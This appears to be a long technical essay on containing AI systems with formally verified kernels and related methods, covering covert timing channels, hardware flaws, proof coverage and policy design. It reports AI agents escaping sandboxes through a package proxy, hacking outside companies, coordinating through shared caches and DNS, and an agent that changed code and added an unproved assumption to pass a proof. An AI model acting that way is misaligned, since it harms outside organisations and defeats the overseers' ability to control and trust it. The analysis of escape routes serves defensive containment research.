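| 0.3 bits per second (with time protection) | 15 hours | 850,000 years |

So a rate limit can protect a large secret and still let a short message out. A company that only wants to stop thieves from copying its model through this channel could accept any rate in the table. If it wants to stop the AI from sending instructions to an accomplice, even the lowest rate is too high for a system that runs overnight. A 256-bit encryption key is also at risk, since it would take about four minutes to leak at 1 bit per second.

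Ge and colleagues call a channel closed or negligible if it carries less than a thousandth of a bit per round. In this experiment, that threshold equals 0.5 bits per second, and sending the 2,000-byte message at that rate would take about nine hours.

Measurement also becomes unreliable at very low leak rates. With the number of samples Ge and colleagues took, random noise alone could look like a leak of 0.0001 bits per round. A real leak of that size might go unnoticed, and it would carry the message in less than four days. More samples would make the test more sensitive, but Ge and colleagues say that sampling can never prove there is no leak. This is a good reason to want a proof about timing, even for a system that has passed every test.

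### Spectre and Rowhammer

Spectre, a class of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2018, showed that an attacker could make fragments of an innocent program act as the sender in a timing channel and reveal the program's secrets. Channels that need a cooperative sender had until then seemed less of a threat than those that leak a program's secrets without its help. Spectre exploits the way modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can detect through timing.

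Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips. The chips store bits as small electric charges in tightly packed rows, and repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. A program can use this to change memory it has no permission to write to.

Spectre and Rowhammer undermine the hardware premise in different ways. A processor vulnerable to Spectre still computes the results its manual describes, but it leaks information through behaviour the manual leaves out. A memory chip with the Rowhammer flaw does not behave as its manual describes, because memory is supposed to keep its contents until something writes to it. The seL4 proofs of correctness and integrity rely on memory keeping its contents as much as the confidentiality proof does.

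seL4's developers say that their predictions no longer apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory. Cosmic rays strike at random, though, while a program can provoke Rowhammer. An AI that did so might break out of its partition without any fault in the kernel or error in the proof.

### Checking a machine against its manual

Kernel developers can rarely inspect the design of a commercial chip, so they must rely on the manufacturer's manual, which may run to thousands of pages. *Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann et al., 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a machine is secure, assuming its manual is correct. Someone first transcribes the relevant parts of the manual into a formal language, along with the settings the software will use and the security property that should hold. The tool then searches for a sequence of steps that violates the property. If it finds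 one, the researchers can try it on the real chip. The tool can also help prove that no sequence of any length violates it.

Fiedler and colleagues modelled eight platforms. They found two critical errors in the documentation, reproduced two known hardware bugs and discovered a new vulnerability in the ThunderX-1, a server chip. The chip has a controller that should keep ordinary software out of protected memory, but ordinary software could change the controller's settings. The vendor, Marvell, confirmed the flaw and issued a fix for its current OCTEON processors, which were also affected. The manual had described the settings accurately, but apparently nobody had worked out the consequences.

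On the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a small microcontroller, the reverse happened. According to the manual, software could get around a protection, but the real chip ignored the attempt.

The tool is also relevant to seL4's assumption about direct memory access. On one chip used to manage servers, Fiedler and colleagues found that the built-in network interface always has access to protected memory, so any software allowed to program it can bypass the protection. They also completed four proofs on three platforms, one of which shows that software can use the ThunderX-1's compression engine without letting it modify unrelated data. Proofs like this could replace some of the assumptions seL4's developers now have to make.

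All these results still depend on the manual being accurate. If a manual describes a safe chip but the real chip is unsafe, Fiedler and colleagues' tool reports no problem. The tool would therefore miss Rowhammer, and its models also leave out timing channels.

### Channels that nobody has listed

A sceptic can object that no list of the ways a physical machine leaks information will ever be complete. Buckley and colleagues mention temperature, power use, electromagnetic radiation and sound, but exclude all four from their proof because an attacker generally needs physical access or proximity to use them. That may be fair for an operating system, but an operator who wants to contain an AI still has to account for anything else in the room that could pick up these signals.

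seL4's developers reply that stating the assumptions makes them much easier to check. Engineers can examine a few specific claims, such as that direct memory access is off, instead of trusting thousands of lines of code.

The work on time protection supports this reply. In Ge and colleagues' design, the kernel loaded its remaining shared data into the cache at every switch, which was supposed to put the cache in a known state. They tested the design and judged the leak through the kernel to be negligible. When Buckley and colleagues tried to formalise the design, they found that loading the data does not guarantee a known state, because the result depends on the cache's rule for discarding data, which chip makers generally don't publish. They concluded that the kernel could avoid the problem by sharing almost no data between partitions and always accessing the remaining shared data in the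 same order.

But this only works for assumptions that are specific enough to test. An experiment can refute the claim that a model includes every information channel by finding one it leaves out, but no experiment can confirm the claim. An operator can still reduce the risk by running the AI on a machine with no other programs, keeping other equipment away from it and limiting how long it runs. At 0.3 bits per second, a five-minute run leaks about 90 bits, enough for a dozen characters.

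## How much of a running AI system has been verified

The coverage premise requires the proof to cover everything through which the AI could affect the outside world. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, that includes a lot of hardware and software. Such models run on accelerators (chips designed for neural network arithmetic), usually many at once. Each accelerator has its own firmware and needs a driver on the host computer. Network cards and switches connect the machines, a scheduler assigns their work, and staff use management software to update and restart them remotely. seL4 would replace only the lowest layer of software on the host processor.

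### Thousands of lines against millions

The first seL4 proof covered 8,500 lines of code. Linux has 40 million, according to an article that Heiser cites, and that count excludes the accelerators' firmware, the switches' software and the scheduler.

The gap in effort would be wider still. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post on Heiser's blog, puts seL4's specification at about 4,900 lines. The proof took 11 person-years, or 20 counting the reusable proof libraries. Heiser's rule is that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A system with a specification 100 times as long would therefore take 10,000 times the effort, or 110,000 person-years even without the libraries. Splitting that system into 100 independent parts, each as complex as seL4, would reduce the total to 1,100 person-years. The calculation is only an illustration, and Heiser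 calls the saving from such splits highly optimistic. The parts' specifications almost always add up to more than the original, and someone must still prove that the parts work together.

The verified kernel is also some way from running on a modern server. Its proofs cover a single processor core, and work to extend them to several cores, each running a separate copy of the kernel, is unfinished. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney writes that seL4's use in large server systems "remains underexplored".

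How much the accelerators matter depends on what the AI is allowed to do with them. If a model only produces text, its accelerator runs code written by engineers, and the model's weights are data for that code. To attack the driver, the model would have to produce numbers that happen to trigger a bug. But an AI agent that writes and runs its own accelerator code can send the driver almost any request.

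A kernel can restrict which parts of the host's memory an accelerator reaches by using an IOMMU, hardware that checks the addresses devices use. The kernel has no such control over data that accelerators send each other over direct links, because that data never passes through the host processor. Large models depend on fast links, so an operator can't simply cut them and has to trust or verify the equipment at both ends.

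### What separate partitions still guarantee

A verified kernel is still useful when some of the software running on it is unverified. If an attacker takes over a driver that runs in its own partition, the attacker gains only the access that partition already had.

Heiser's group builds LionsOS, an operating system on top of seL4, in this way. Each driver is a separate program, and some are very small. A second-year university student wrote one for an Ethernet controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. When a device is too complicated to write a new driver for, LionsOS runs the unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Heiser's example design for a shop's payment terminal does this for the graphics chip, the kind of device most similar to an AI accelerator. The kernel and the IOMMU keep a faulty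 driver from damaging the rest of the system, but Heiser says a safety-critical device should not rely on a driver reused in this way.

Some parts have to work correctly however well the operator divides up the rest:

- The kernel, the processor and the IOMMU maintain the partitions.
- The program that sets up the system decides which partitions can communicate.
- The checker decides which of the AI's messages to forward.
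- Any component that serves several partitions can pass data between them by mistake. LionsOS has "virtualisers" that share one device among several programs, and it relies on them to keep those programs apart.
- The network driver handles messages after the checker has approved them. If an approved message can exploit a bug in the driver, the AI gets its own code running on the far side of the checker.

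Several of these are small enough to verify. Most LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and Heiser reports that automated tools seem able to verify them. He expects his group to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027.

Drivers are harder to verify because the proof needs an accurate description of the device. Michal Podhradsky of Galois reports in a seL4 Summit abstract that his team verified an existing Ethernet driver, along with a model of the device that they reconstructed from a datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns in another abstract that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group instead derives its descriptions from the source code of an open chip design. An operator can't do that with an accelerator whose design is secret.

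### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

The best field evidence for this kind of isolation comes from a helicopter in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). In 2013, before the helicopter was rebuilt, its mission computer ran a single large application on Linux, and a "red team" of professional attackers gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they chose.

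Boeing's engineers began by moving that application, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that this step adds no security by itself. Security improved when they split the application into partitions and rewrote the important ones in a safer programming language. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux and expected it to have vulnerabilities.

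The red team had all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full control of the camera's partition, but it failed to break out. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the pilot never touched the controls. At DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited hackers to steal an seL4-based drone. According to Heiser, nobody compromised it.

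This is good evidence because the attackers knew everything about the system and began inside it, and the same aircraft had failed badly without the new design. However, the published account comes from seL4's own developers, and the test covered less than containment would need.

First, the attackers were trying to disturb the flight. The account doesn't describe any attempt to leak information slowly through timing, and the proofs don't cover such leaks. For a quadcopter with the same basic design, the developers also assumed that the encryption was sound and excluded radio jamming and flooding of the ground station's radio link.

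The proofs had gaps too. The proof for the program that sets up the partitions covered a precise model of that program, but not yet its code. The link between the kernel's theorems and the security analysis of the whole vehicle was informal.

The helicopter could also tolerate faults that a contained AI's machine could not. Its network software was ordinary, unverified C. An attacker who took over that software could alter or inject packets, but the flight computer would obey only commands with the right cryptographic authentication. That protects the helicopter from forged commands, but containment has to protect the network from what is inside the machine, so a hijacked network component is the kind of failure the operator is trying to prevent.

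The developers say that "returns will diminish" when security depends on too many trusted components or very large ones. A cluster that runs a frontier model fits that description much better than a helicopter's mission computer.

### Isolation without proofs

A small, carefully written kernel may not be enough without a proof. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels: QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. The INTEGRITY product family includes the certified INTEGRITY-178B, but Heiser does not say whether the flaws affected that version.

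The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial products. According to another seL4 Summit abstract, by Nils Brand of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, QNX runs in more than 275 million cars, so attackers have had far more reason to study it than to study seL4. A complete commercial system also includes services outside its kernel, whereas seL4's clean record covers only its verified code. Still, the vulnerabilities show that a microkernel design does not eliminate critical flaws by itself.

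AI has made such flaws more dangerous. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 a model with strong hacking skills escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from a minimal system designed for security. An ordinary virtual machine relies on a large amount of code that nobody has proved correct, and the result suggests that a capable model can find mistakes in such code faster than maintainers remove them.

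The test is therefore evidence against unverified isolation, but it isn't direct evidence about verified kernels, because it didn't include any. If anything, it makes verification coverage more urgent, since an operator could run seL4 at the bottom of a machine and still rely on similar unverified code for networking and devices.

### A kernel verified by AI agents

Some proposals for provably safe AI rely on AI to write the proofs. If proofs became easy enough to write, they could cover much more of the machine.

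The most relevant attempt so far is the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The work took 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework, and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions plus the rent of some cloud machines. Even if both worked every day, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4 and its libraries.

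Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter, and the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines. Nobody has to read most of this, because a proof checker called Rocq verifies each step. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also moved the proofs to a new version of the kernel 26 times, and a typical update took 35 minutes of agent time. Quick updates matter for verifying drivers and firmware, which manufacturers revise constantly.

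In some respects the proof goes further than seL4's. xv6 runs on several cores and includes a file system and a disk driver. The proof applies to the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, so it covers the boot code and the assembly code, which seL4's developers have to assume are correct. It also covers a disk that uses direct memory access. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that comes with it. One of these bugs could cause a processor to run leftover instructions from an earlier program when it started a new one.

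The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", for instance, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Anyone relying on this result has to trust the proof checker, the script that converts the compiled kernel into a form the checker can read, and the models of the processor, memory and devices. The theorem's statement depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line processor model.

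Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their models with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, their model of the disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them, so they had to correct the model and redo part of the proof. Having an AI write the proof doesn't make it any easier to ensure that the hardware behaves as the model assumes.

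For containment, the most important omission is noninterference, the theorem that a contained AI requires. Kaashoek and Zeldovich state that their proof does not rule out one program leaking data to another. They added a sandbox for untrusted programs and proved that a program inside it can change only files it already has open. But once an untrusted program has run there, the theorem allows the console to show anything until the machine restarts, because the program keeps its access to the console and might print a fake command prompt.

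The agents also needed close supervision. They were poor at inventing useful abstractions and often spent days making no progress. One agent could not complete a proof because of a bug it had not noticed, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past the problem.

A subtler failure involved the theorem that files survive a crash. The agents had proved a version that assumed every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so the theorem was true but useless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the two researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether the work was finished. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake because the proof is valid.

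### What a proof's size hides

Researchers often compare the efficiency of verification projects by counting lines of proof per line of code. The agents needed about 190 for xv6, ten times the roughly 19 that people needed for seL4, but the agents finished in a fraction of the time. The xv6 proof is so long partly because the agents deliberately wrote out steps at length to make the checker run faster. When an agent later translated everything for another proof checker, Lean, the result was about half the size.

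Heiser had already called this ratio "a meaningless metric", mainly because it ignores what the proof establishes. His example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output be in order and have the same length as the input, a function that returns 0, 1, 2 for every three-number list passes. If it also requires every number in the output to come from the input, a function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 still passes. To rule out both mistakes, the specification must also require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input. Each added requirement makes the proof longer without changing the code.

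The ratio of proof to code can be misleading, as the figures in Heiser's post show. SeKVM, a verified part of a virtual-machine system, needed only 6.4 lines of proof per line of code, a third of seL4's ratio. But seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long. If proofs grow with the square of the specification, seL4's should be about 8 times as long as SeKVM's, and it is about 7 times as long. The difference in specification length would therefore account for most of SeKVM's apparent gain in efficiency. Heiser also corrects the usual figure of 200,000 lines for seL4's proof, although his 2026 article repeats that figure. People wrote 165,000 of those lines, and software generated the rest.

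Nobody has shown whether the square rule holds for proofs that AI agents write, because the study behind it looked only at proofs that people had guided by hand. However, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing an existing specification was the slowest part of their work, because one change could affect many files. That fits Heiser's explanation of the rule, that everything in a kernel depends on everything else.

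On this evidence, AI could soon make it practical to verify the checkers, virtualisers and simpler drivers around a kernel like seL4. These components are small, and people can specify what each one should do. A commercial accelerator often has no reliable description to prove anything against, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve that problem.

### Correct parts and a faulty whole

Verifying more components may not make the whole system reliable, because every component can behave exactly as proved while the system still does something nobody expected. Anjana Rajan, who led US national security policy on formal methods at the White House, raises this objection in her seL4 Summit keynote abstract, writing that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability."

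xv6 provides a neat example. It had two ways of writing to the console, one for the kernel's own messages and one for other programs. The agents proved each of them correct. But both proofs relied on exclusive control of the same output buffer, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not combine them into a single theorem. The conflict turned out to be a real bug, since the two could write at the same moment and overflow the buffer.

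Rajan's objection is strong against a collection of separate proofs but weaker against a single theorem about the whole system, because proving such a theorem exposes the conflicts. The helicopter had no such theorem, although seL4's developers thought one was feasible. xv6, a teaching system, has one that covers the text on its console. An equivalent theorem for an AI cluster would have to describe every machine that can send anything out of the building.

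### Trusting less instead of proving more

Another way to meet the coverage premise is to reduce the amount of software that needs to be correct. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with the confidential-computing features of recent processors, which protect a virtual machine's memory even from the host computer's operating system. The proposal followed reports from AI laboratories that agents had escaped their sandboxes.

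Airlock uses two such virtual machines. The first holds the agent and its tools. The second holds a supervisor that checks every file and network request against the operator's policy, manages passwords and keys, and keeps a log. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so its requests have to go through the supervisor. The design is meant to achieve Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity through hardware. The policy still applies if the agent takes complete control of the operating system in its own virtual machine, even if the host's operating system is also hostile and working with the agent.

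That removes a great deal of software from the trusted computing base. The base still includes the processor, its firmware (including Abdollahi and colleagues' additions) and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, which has its own kernel, policy software and device software. The design assumes, but does not prove, that these components correctly handle whatever the agent sends them. A verified kernel might help here. In a seL4 Summit abstract, Alexander Weidinger of Fraunhofer AISEC describes work on running seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors.

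The prototype runs on a development board that only approximates the performance of the intended hardware. Small network messages and file operations slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to close every covert channel. An agent working with the host could still send signals through the timing of certain requests or competition for shared hardware. They also exclude physical attacks and the misuse of online services that the policy allows.

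Airlock also leaves out much of the equipment that makes coverage so difficult. The agent's virtual machine contains the software that calls a language model, but a frontier model typically runs in a data centre elsewhere. The accelerators there, along with their drivers, firmware and network links, are outside the airlock.

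## What the permitted channels let through

The policy premise requires that the rules for what may cross the boundary match what the operators meant to allow. A useful AI needs a way to send out its work, and a separation kernel enforces whatever rules its configuration sets for that exit. The separation theorem held even for a checker that forwarded every message, so any assurance about what leaves through the exit has to come from something other than the theorem.

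Operators also have good reasons to keep giving AI systems more access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), a year earlier the company would have refused to give its AI model, Claude, enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants such access routinely, and its developers get more done as a result. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, according to Anthropic, but a single failure can do more damage when the model has more access.

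### OpenAI's one permitted connection

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had attacked outside organisations from inside test environments. OpenAI's agents escaped through the only service they were allowed to use, a proxy that fetches software packages on request. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that agents in the company's training and evaluation systems began looking for a way onto the open internet around April. By late May they had found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used them to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. Nobody had told them to do this, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, although OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails for the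 test.

A verified kernel underneath the agents would have let them reach only the proxy. On Green's account, they didn't need to break that rule to get out. The kernel's policy would have specified only that the agents may affect the proxy and the proxy may affect the internet. The "software packages only" rule was in the proxy's own code, which had flaws. So the set S of effects that the kernel's policy permitted would have included anything a hijacked proxy could send, which is far more than OpenAI meant to allow. Counting the proxy's rule as part of S instead would make the coverage premise fail, because no proof covered the proxy.

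A kernel could have supported a better design. OpenAI could have put a small verified checker between the proxy and the internet that passed only requests for listed packages. It could also have loaded copies of the packages in advance and given the proxy no internet connection, but the agents would then have had to do without any package that wasn't preloaded.

Kernel proofs might have mattered more in July, when the agents sent the proxy so much traffic that it crashed. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the machine but left a known flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. Green implies that the flaw helped them, though he doesn't explain how. If that copy of Linux had run in a partition on seL4, taking it over would have given the agents only the access the partition already had. An ordinary virtual machine is meant to give the same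 protection, but the security expert Bruce Schneier says flatly in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that it won't work. A verified kernel might have protected OpenAI's cluster, but Hugging Face would still have been exposed, because the proxy's partition needed internet access to do its job.

Part of the failure was human. According to Green, a security team at OpenAI saw an agent posting messages on the proxy in late May and did nothing about it.

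In September, OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates names such as "example.org" into network addresses. Almost every networked program needs DNS, so it's easy to permit without recognizing it as a way out. A kernel would handle DNS like any other permitted path.

### Agents in separate boxes, with one service in common

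The agents had also used the proxy to communicate with each other. Green says they turned it into a shared message board and began dividing up the work.

Separating the agents from each other does not prevent this. Suppose a thousand agents each run in their own partition, and the policy forbids all 499,500 possible direct connections between pairs of them. If every agent may exchange data with one proxy, the policy still allows any agent to affect the proxy and the proxy to affect any other agent. The theorem guarantees that messages between agents go through the proxy, so it does not rule out the messages these agents send that way.

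A package proxy normally keeps copies of packages in a cache so that it can answer repeated requests quickly. If one agent can cause the cache to hold something that another agent can retrieve, that item can serve as a message. With language models, the message may also work as an instruction. Security researcher Ariel Fogel, in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), explains that these models process their instructions and the documents they retrieve as one sequence of text. They have no reliable way to give some parts more authority than others, so an agent that reads a shared cache may follow instructions another agent left there. Green mentions evidence from OpenAI's researchers that models will pass self-copying instructions to one another, although he says nobody has yet seen this happen outside research.

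Making the store read-only may not stop agents from signaling through it. If the proxy fetches packages on demand, a request changes what the store contains, and a second agent may be able to tell whether someone has already asked for a given package. Lampson's locked file carries signals in the same way. Operators can avoid the problem by filling the store in advance and then freezing it, so that nothing an agent does can change what another agent retrieves. The remaining signals would be in the timing. Giving each agent its own proxy also works, but it requires running a thousand proxies.

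### Anthropic's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the company examined more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed.

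A verified kernel would have carried this traffic, because the connection was part of the configuration and therefore in S. The operators had meant to allow no connection at all, so the policy premise clearly failed.

Other kinds of verification might have helped. If the intended architecture had no network connection, seL4's configuration proofs would have failed for a machine that had one. But such a proof covers only the machine itself, so it wouldn't detect a wrong setting in the partner's cloud account. A cruder safeguard would be to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

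An auditor who reviewed a sample of the records afterwards would probably have missed the problem. If each case was a single run, checking 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have given about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the three cases. Two of the affected companies learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic told them.

Other AI developers have made mistakes like Anthropic's. Infocom reports that one of Meta's models broke into another company because of a similar error in its tests. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities.

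### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary requests

A common way to restrict an exit is an allow-list of the commands an agent may use. Fogel warns that allow-lists have made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. It is hard to predict from a command's name what it will do with a particular file or address, or after a hundred earlier commands.

Moon and Varshney's containment verification can account for all of this. They apply it to an agentic framework, the software that turns an AI model's output into requests such as "read this file" and carries them out.

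First, the framework's developers define a fixed set of actions, each with a fixed form. Moon and Varshney call these "typed actions". A "read" action, for example, might consist of the word "read" and a file path.

The AI is then represented in the proof as a procedure with no body. In Dafny, the programming language used for the proof, this means the proof must cover any action of the right type that the procedure could return at any moment, which verifiers call "havoc". The AI's training, intelligence and intentions are therefore irrelevant to the proof, just as they are in a kernel proof that quantifies over every history.

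The boundary policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, where s is the state before the step, a is the action the AI requests, e is the event that crosses the boundary, and s′ is the state after the step. When the framework refuses a request, e is an event with no effect. The state can record earlier steps, so the policy can limit totals as well as single actions.

Finally, the verifier compares two machines, a simple abstract one that expresses the policy clearly and a concrete one that models the real framework. A relation R says which states of the two machines correspond, and a relation Q does the same for events. The proof must establish three conditions:

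1. R1: the two starting states correspond.
2. R2: whenever the concrete machine takes a step from a state that corresponds to an abstract one, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action, producing a corresponding event and ending in a corresponding state.
3. R3: if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

Suppose an AI may send at most three messages. The abstract machine keeps a number n, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 after each message. It sends a message only if n is below 3. The concrete machine keeps a log of the messages instead. Their states correspond when n equals the length of the log.

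R1 holds because the log starts empty. R2 holds because sending a message adds one entry to the log and 1 to n, and both machines block further messages after three. R3 holds because n is below 3 exactly when the log has fewer than three entries.

If a programmer wrote "at most 3" where the code needs "below 3", the concrete machine would send a fourth message when the log already held three. The abstract machine does not allow a fourth, so it would have no corresponding event, R2 would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

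### What the soundness theorem covers

In their soundness theorem, Moon and Varshney show that if the abstract machine obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and R1 to R3 hold, then the concrete machine obeys its own policy whatever AI is connected to it. To prove this, they take any run of the concrete machine and use R1 to find a matching starting state in the abstract machine. They then apply R2 at each step to build an abstract run with the same actions. The abstract run obeys its policy by assumption, and R3 then implies that the concrete run obeys its own.

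As in the unwinding theorem, checking single steps replaces checking infinitely many histories. But Π is a property of a single run, whereas noninterference compares two. Containment verification can therefore prove that an agent never writes to an address outside a list, but a proof of this form doesn't show that a secret has no influence on what the agent writes to the listed addresses.

A proof about the concrete machine applies to a deployed agent only if effect exclusivity holds, meaning that every outside effect passes through the verified interface and the proof's events represent it accurately. Moon and Varshney exclude direct calls to other Python code, network access that the framework doesn't control, and faults in the operating system or hardware. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to deal with these.

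A separation kernel is well suited to this. If the AI's partition can reach only the framework's partition, and only the framework can reach the network driver, the kernel's theorem proves much of what effect exclusivity assumes. The kernel proof establishes that the AI can't bypass the framework, and the framework proof establishes what the framework accepts.

Even together, they might not have stopped OpenAI's agents. A verified framework could have approved the action "fetch this package" and recorded that event while the request exploited a flaw in the proxy. The event in the proof would then not match what happened outside.

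### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small agentic framework. They gave it four kinds of action and a policy with three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, use only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Dafny verified the proofs and compiled the verified code to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden requests, the compiled program recorded only permitted events. Moon and Varshney believe theirs is the first proof of its kind for an agentic framework.

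AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (fragments of text) per run across four runs on two example agents. Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The method seems to require little computation, at least at this scale.

The four actions are a serious limitation because programming agents commonly have an action that runs any command the model writes. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that with such an action, the guarantee can be no stronger than whatever controls the commands. Even the rule about files depends on details outside the proof, since a path inside the workspace can lead to a file outside it if the operating system follows a shortcut.

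Another risk of using AI to write the specification is that the specification will be trivially true. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model write the security property without seeing the framework's code. They also added three automatic checks for empty or undiscriminating specifications, and compared the results with those from a version in which the model could see the code.

For the second example agent, which retrieves documents, the template for security properties had no field for the effect that needed controlling. The model with access to the code identified the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. A rule about every entry in that field was true because there were no entries, so Dafny accepted the proof and all three checks passed. The model without access to the code used an existing field as a stand-in, which gave its rule something to apply to. Moon and Varshney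 conclude that their checks aren't sufficient and the pipeline needs another one for this case.

They also say explicitly that no boundary policy of this kind can cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because these depend on what a message means and the policy doesn't take meaning into account. If "reply to the user" is a permitted action, the proof holds whether the reply is helpful or manipulative. For these problems they recommend methods that are applied to the model itself, which they acknowledge can't rule out every failure.

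### Making the AI prove that its output is acceptable

In a small prototype of "formal confinement", the user writes a specification for the proof checker Lean. It has a precondition (what the program may assume about its input) and a postcondition (what must be true of its result). The AI in the box writes a program in Imp, a tiny language, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The program may leave the box only if the proof is valid.

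The prototype's developers measured what they call the verification burden, the "cognition" needed to supply a proof once the AI has supplied the program. It ranged from 1.5 to 4.2, so the proof took a few times as much cognition as the program, which is acceptable for important work. They caution that the setting is so restricted that it satisfies Lampson's rules with almost no effort, and that software with files, networks and several users would be much harder to specify.

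A valid proof also doesn't determine how much the AI can communicate. Suppose the precondition is that n is a non-negative whole number, and the postcondition is that the result equals the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The AI could submit a loop that adds the numbers one at a time, or a single line that computes n(n + 1)/2. Both programs are correct, so the choice between them can carry one bit. Twenty independent two-way choices, such as between variable names or between orders of steps, would give about a million correct programs and carry 20 bits.

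The operator can remove this freedom by running the program inside the box and releasing only the result. For n = 10, the postcondition allows only the answer 55, so the AI can choose only whether to answer, and when. If a specification allows k different outputs for a given question, an answer can carry at most log₂ k bits, apart from timing and refusals. When only one answer is allowed, proof can close the permitted channel almost completely. Unlike a request for a business plan, factorising a product of two primes has only one allowed answer if the specification rules out 1 as a factor and requires the smaller factor first.

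### What isolation adds to a proof about actions

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) apply a similar idea to agents that act in the world. The people involved write a contract that states what must remain true while the agent works. Before each action, the agent submits a proof that the action keeps those conditions true, whatever the outside world sends back. A program called the Airlock (not Abdollahi and colleagues' system of the same name) checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct.

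Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it can't prove that the booking meets these conditions, because the hotel has no rating. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is too low. A second hotel gets an 8, and the agent can prove that booking it for 900 euros meets all three conditions. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger. The agent tries, and the Airlock blocks it because the stranger isn't an approved recipient. The Airlock doesn't have to detect either the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

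Ciliberto and colleagues think this is easier than writing a policy about actions. It's easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would cause a crash. Under their scheme, the contract states the condition and the agent has to prove that each action is safe. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is quick.

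All of this depends on isolation, because the proofs rely on descriptions of what each tool does, for example that a hotel will charge no more than the amount in the booking. If the agent could also contact the hotel privately and agree to an extra charge, its proof about the 900 euros would still be valid, but the family could end up paying more than 2,000. Whether the description of the booking tool was true would then depend on the agent's behaviour, which nobody can verify.

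If the contract's tools are the agent's only way to affect the world, this problem disappears. Ciliberto and colleagues can then state their assumptions without mentioning the agent. Somebody has to justify the description of the booking tool only once, because the justification holds for every agent that uses the tool, including a malicious one. A proof about a separation kernel can establish that no other path exists among those in its model. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the parties instead trust the Airlock's published software and use remote attestation, in which hardware certifies which software a machine is running. Attestation can confirm that the expected software is running, but not that it isolates the agent.

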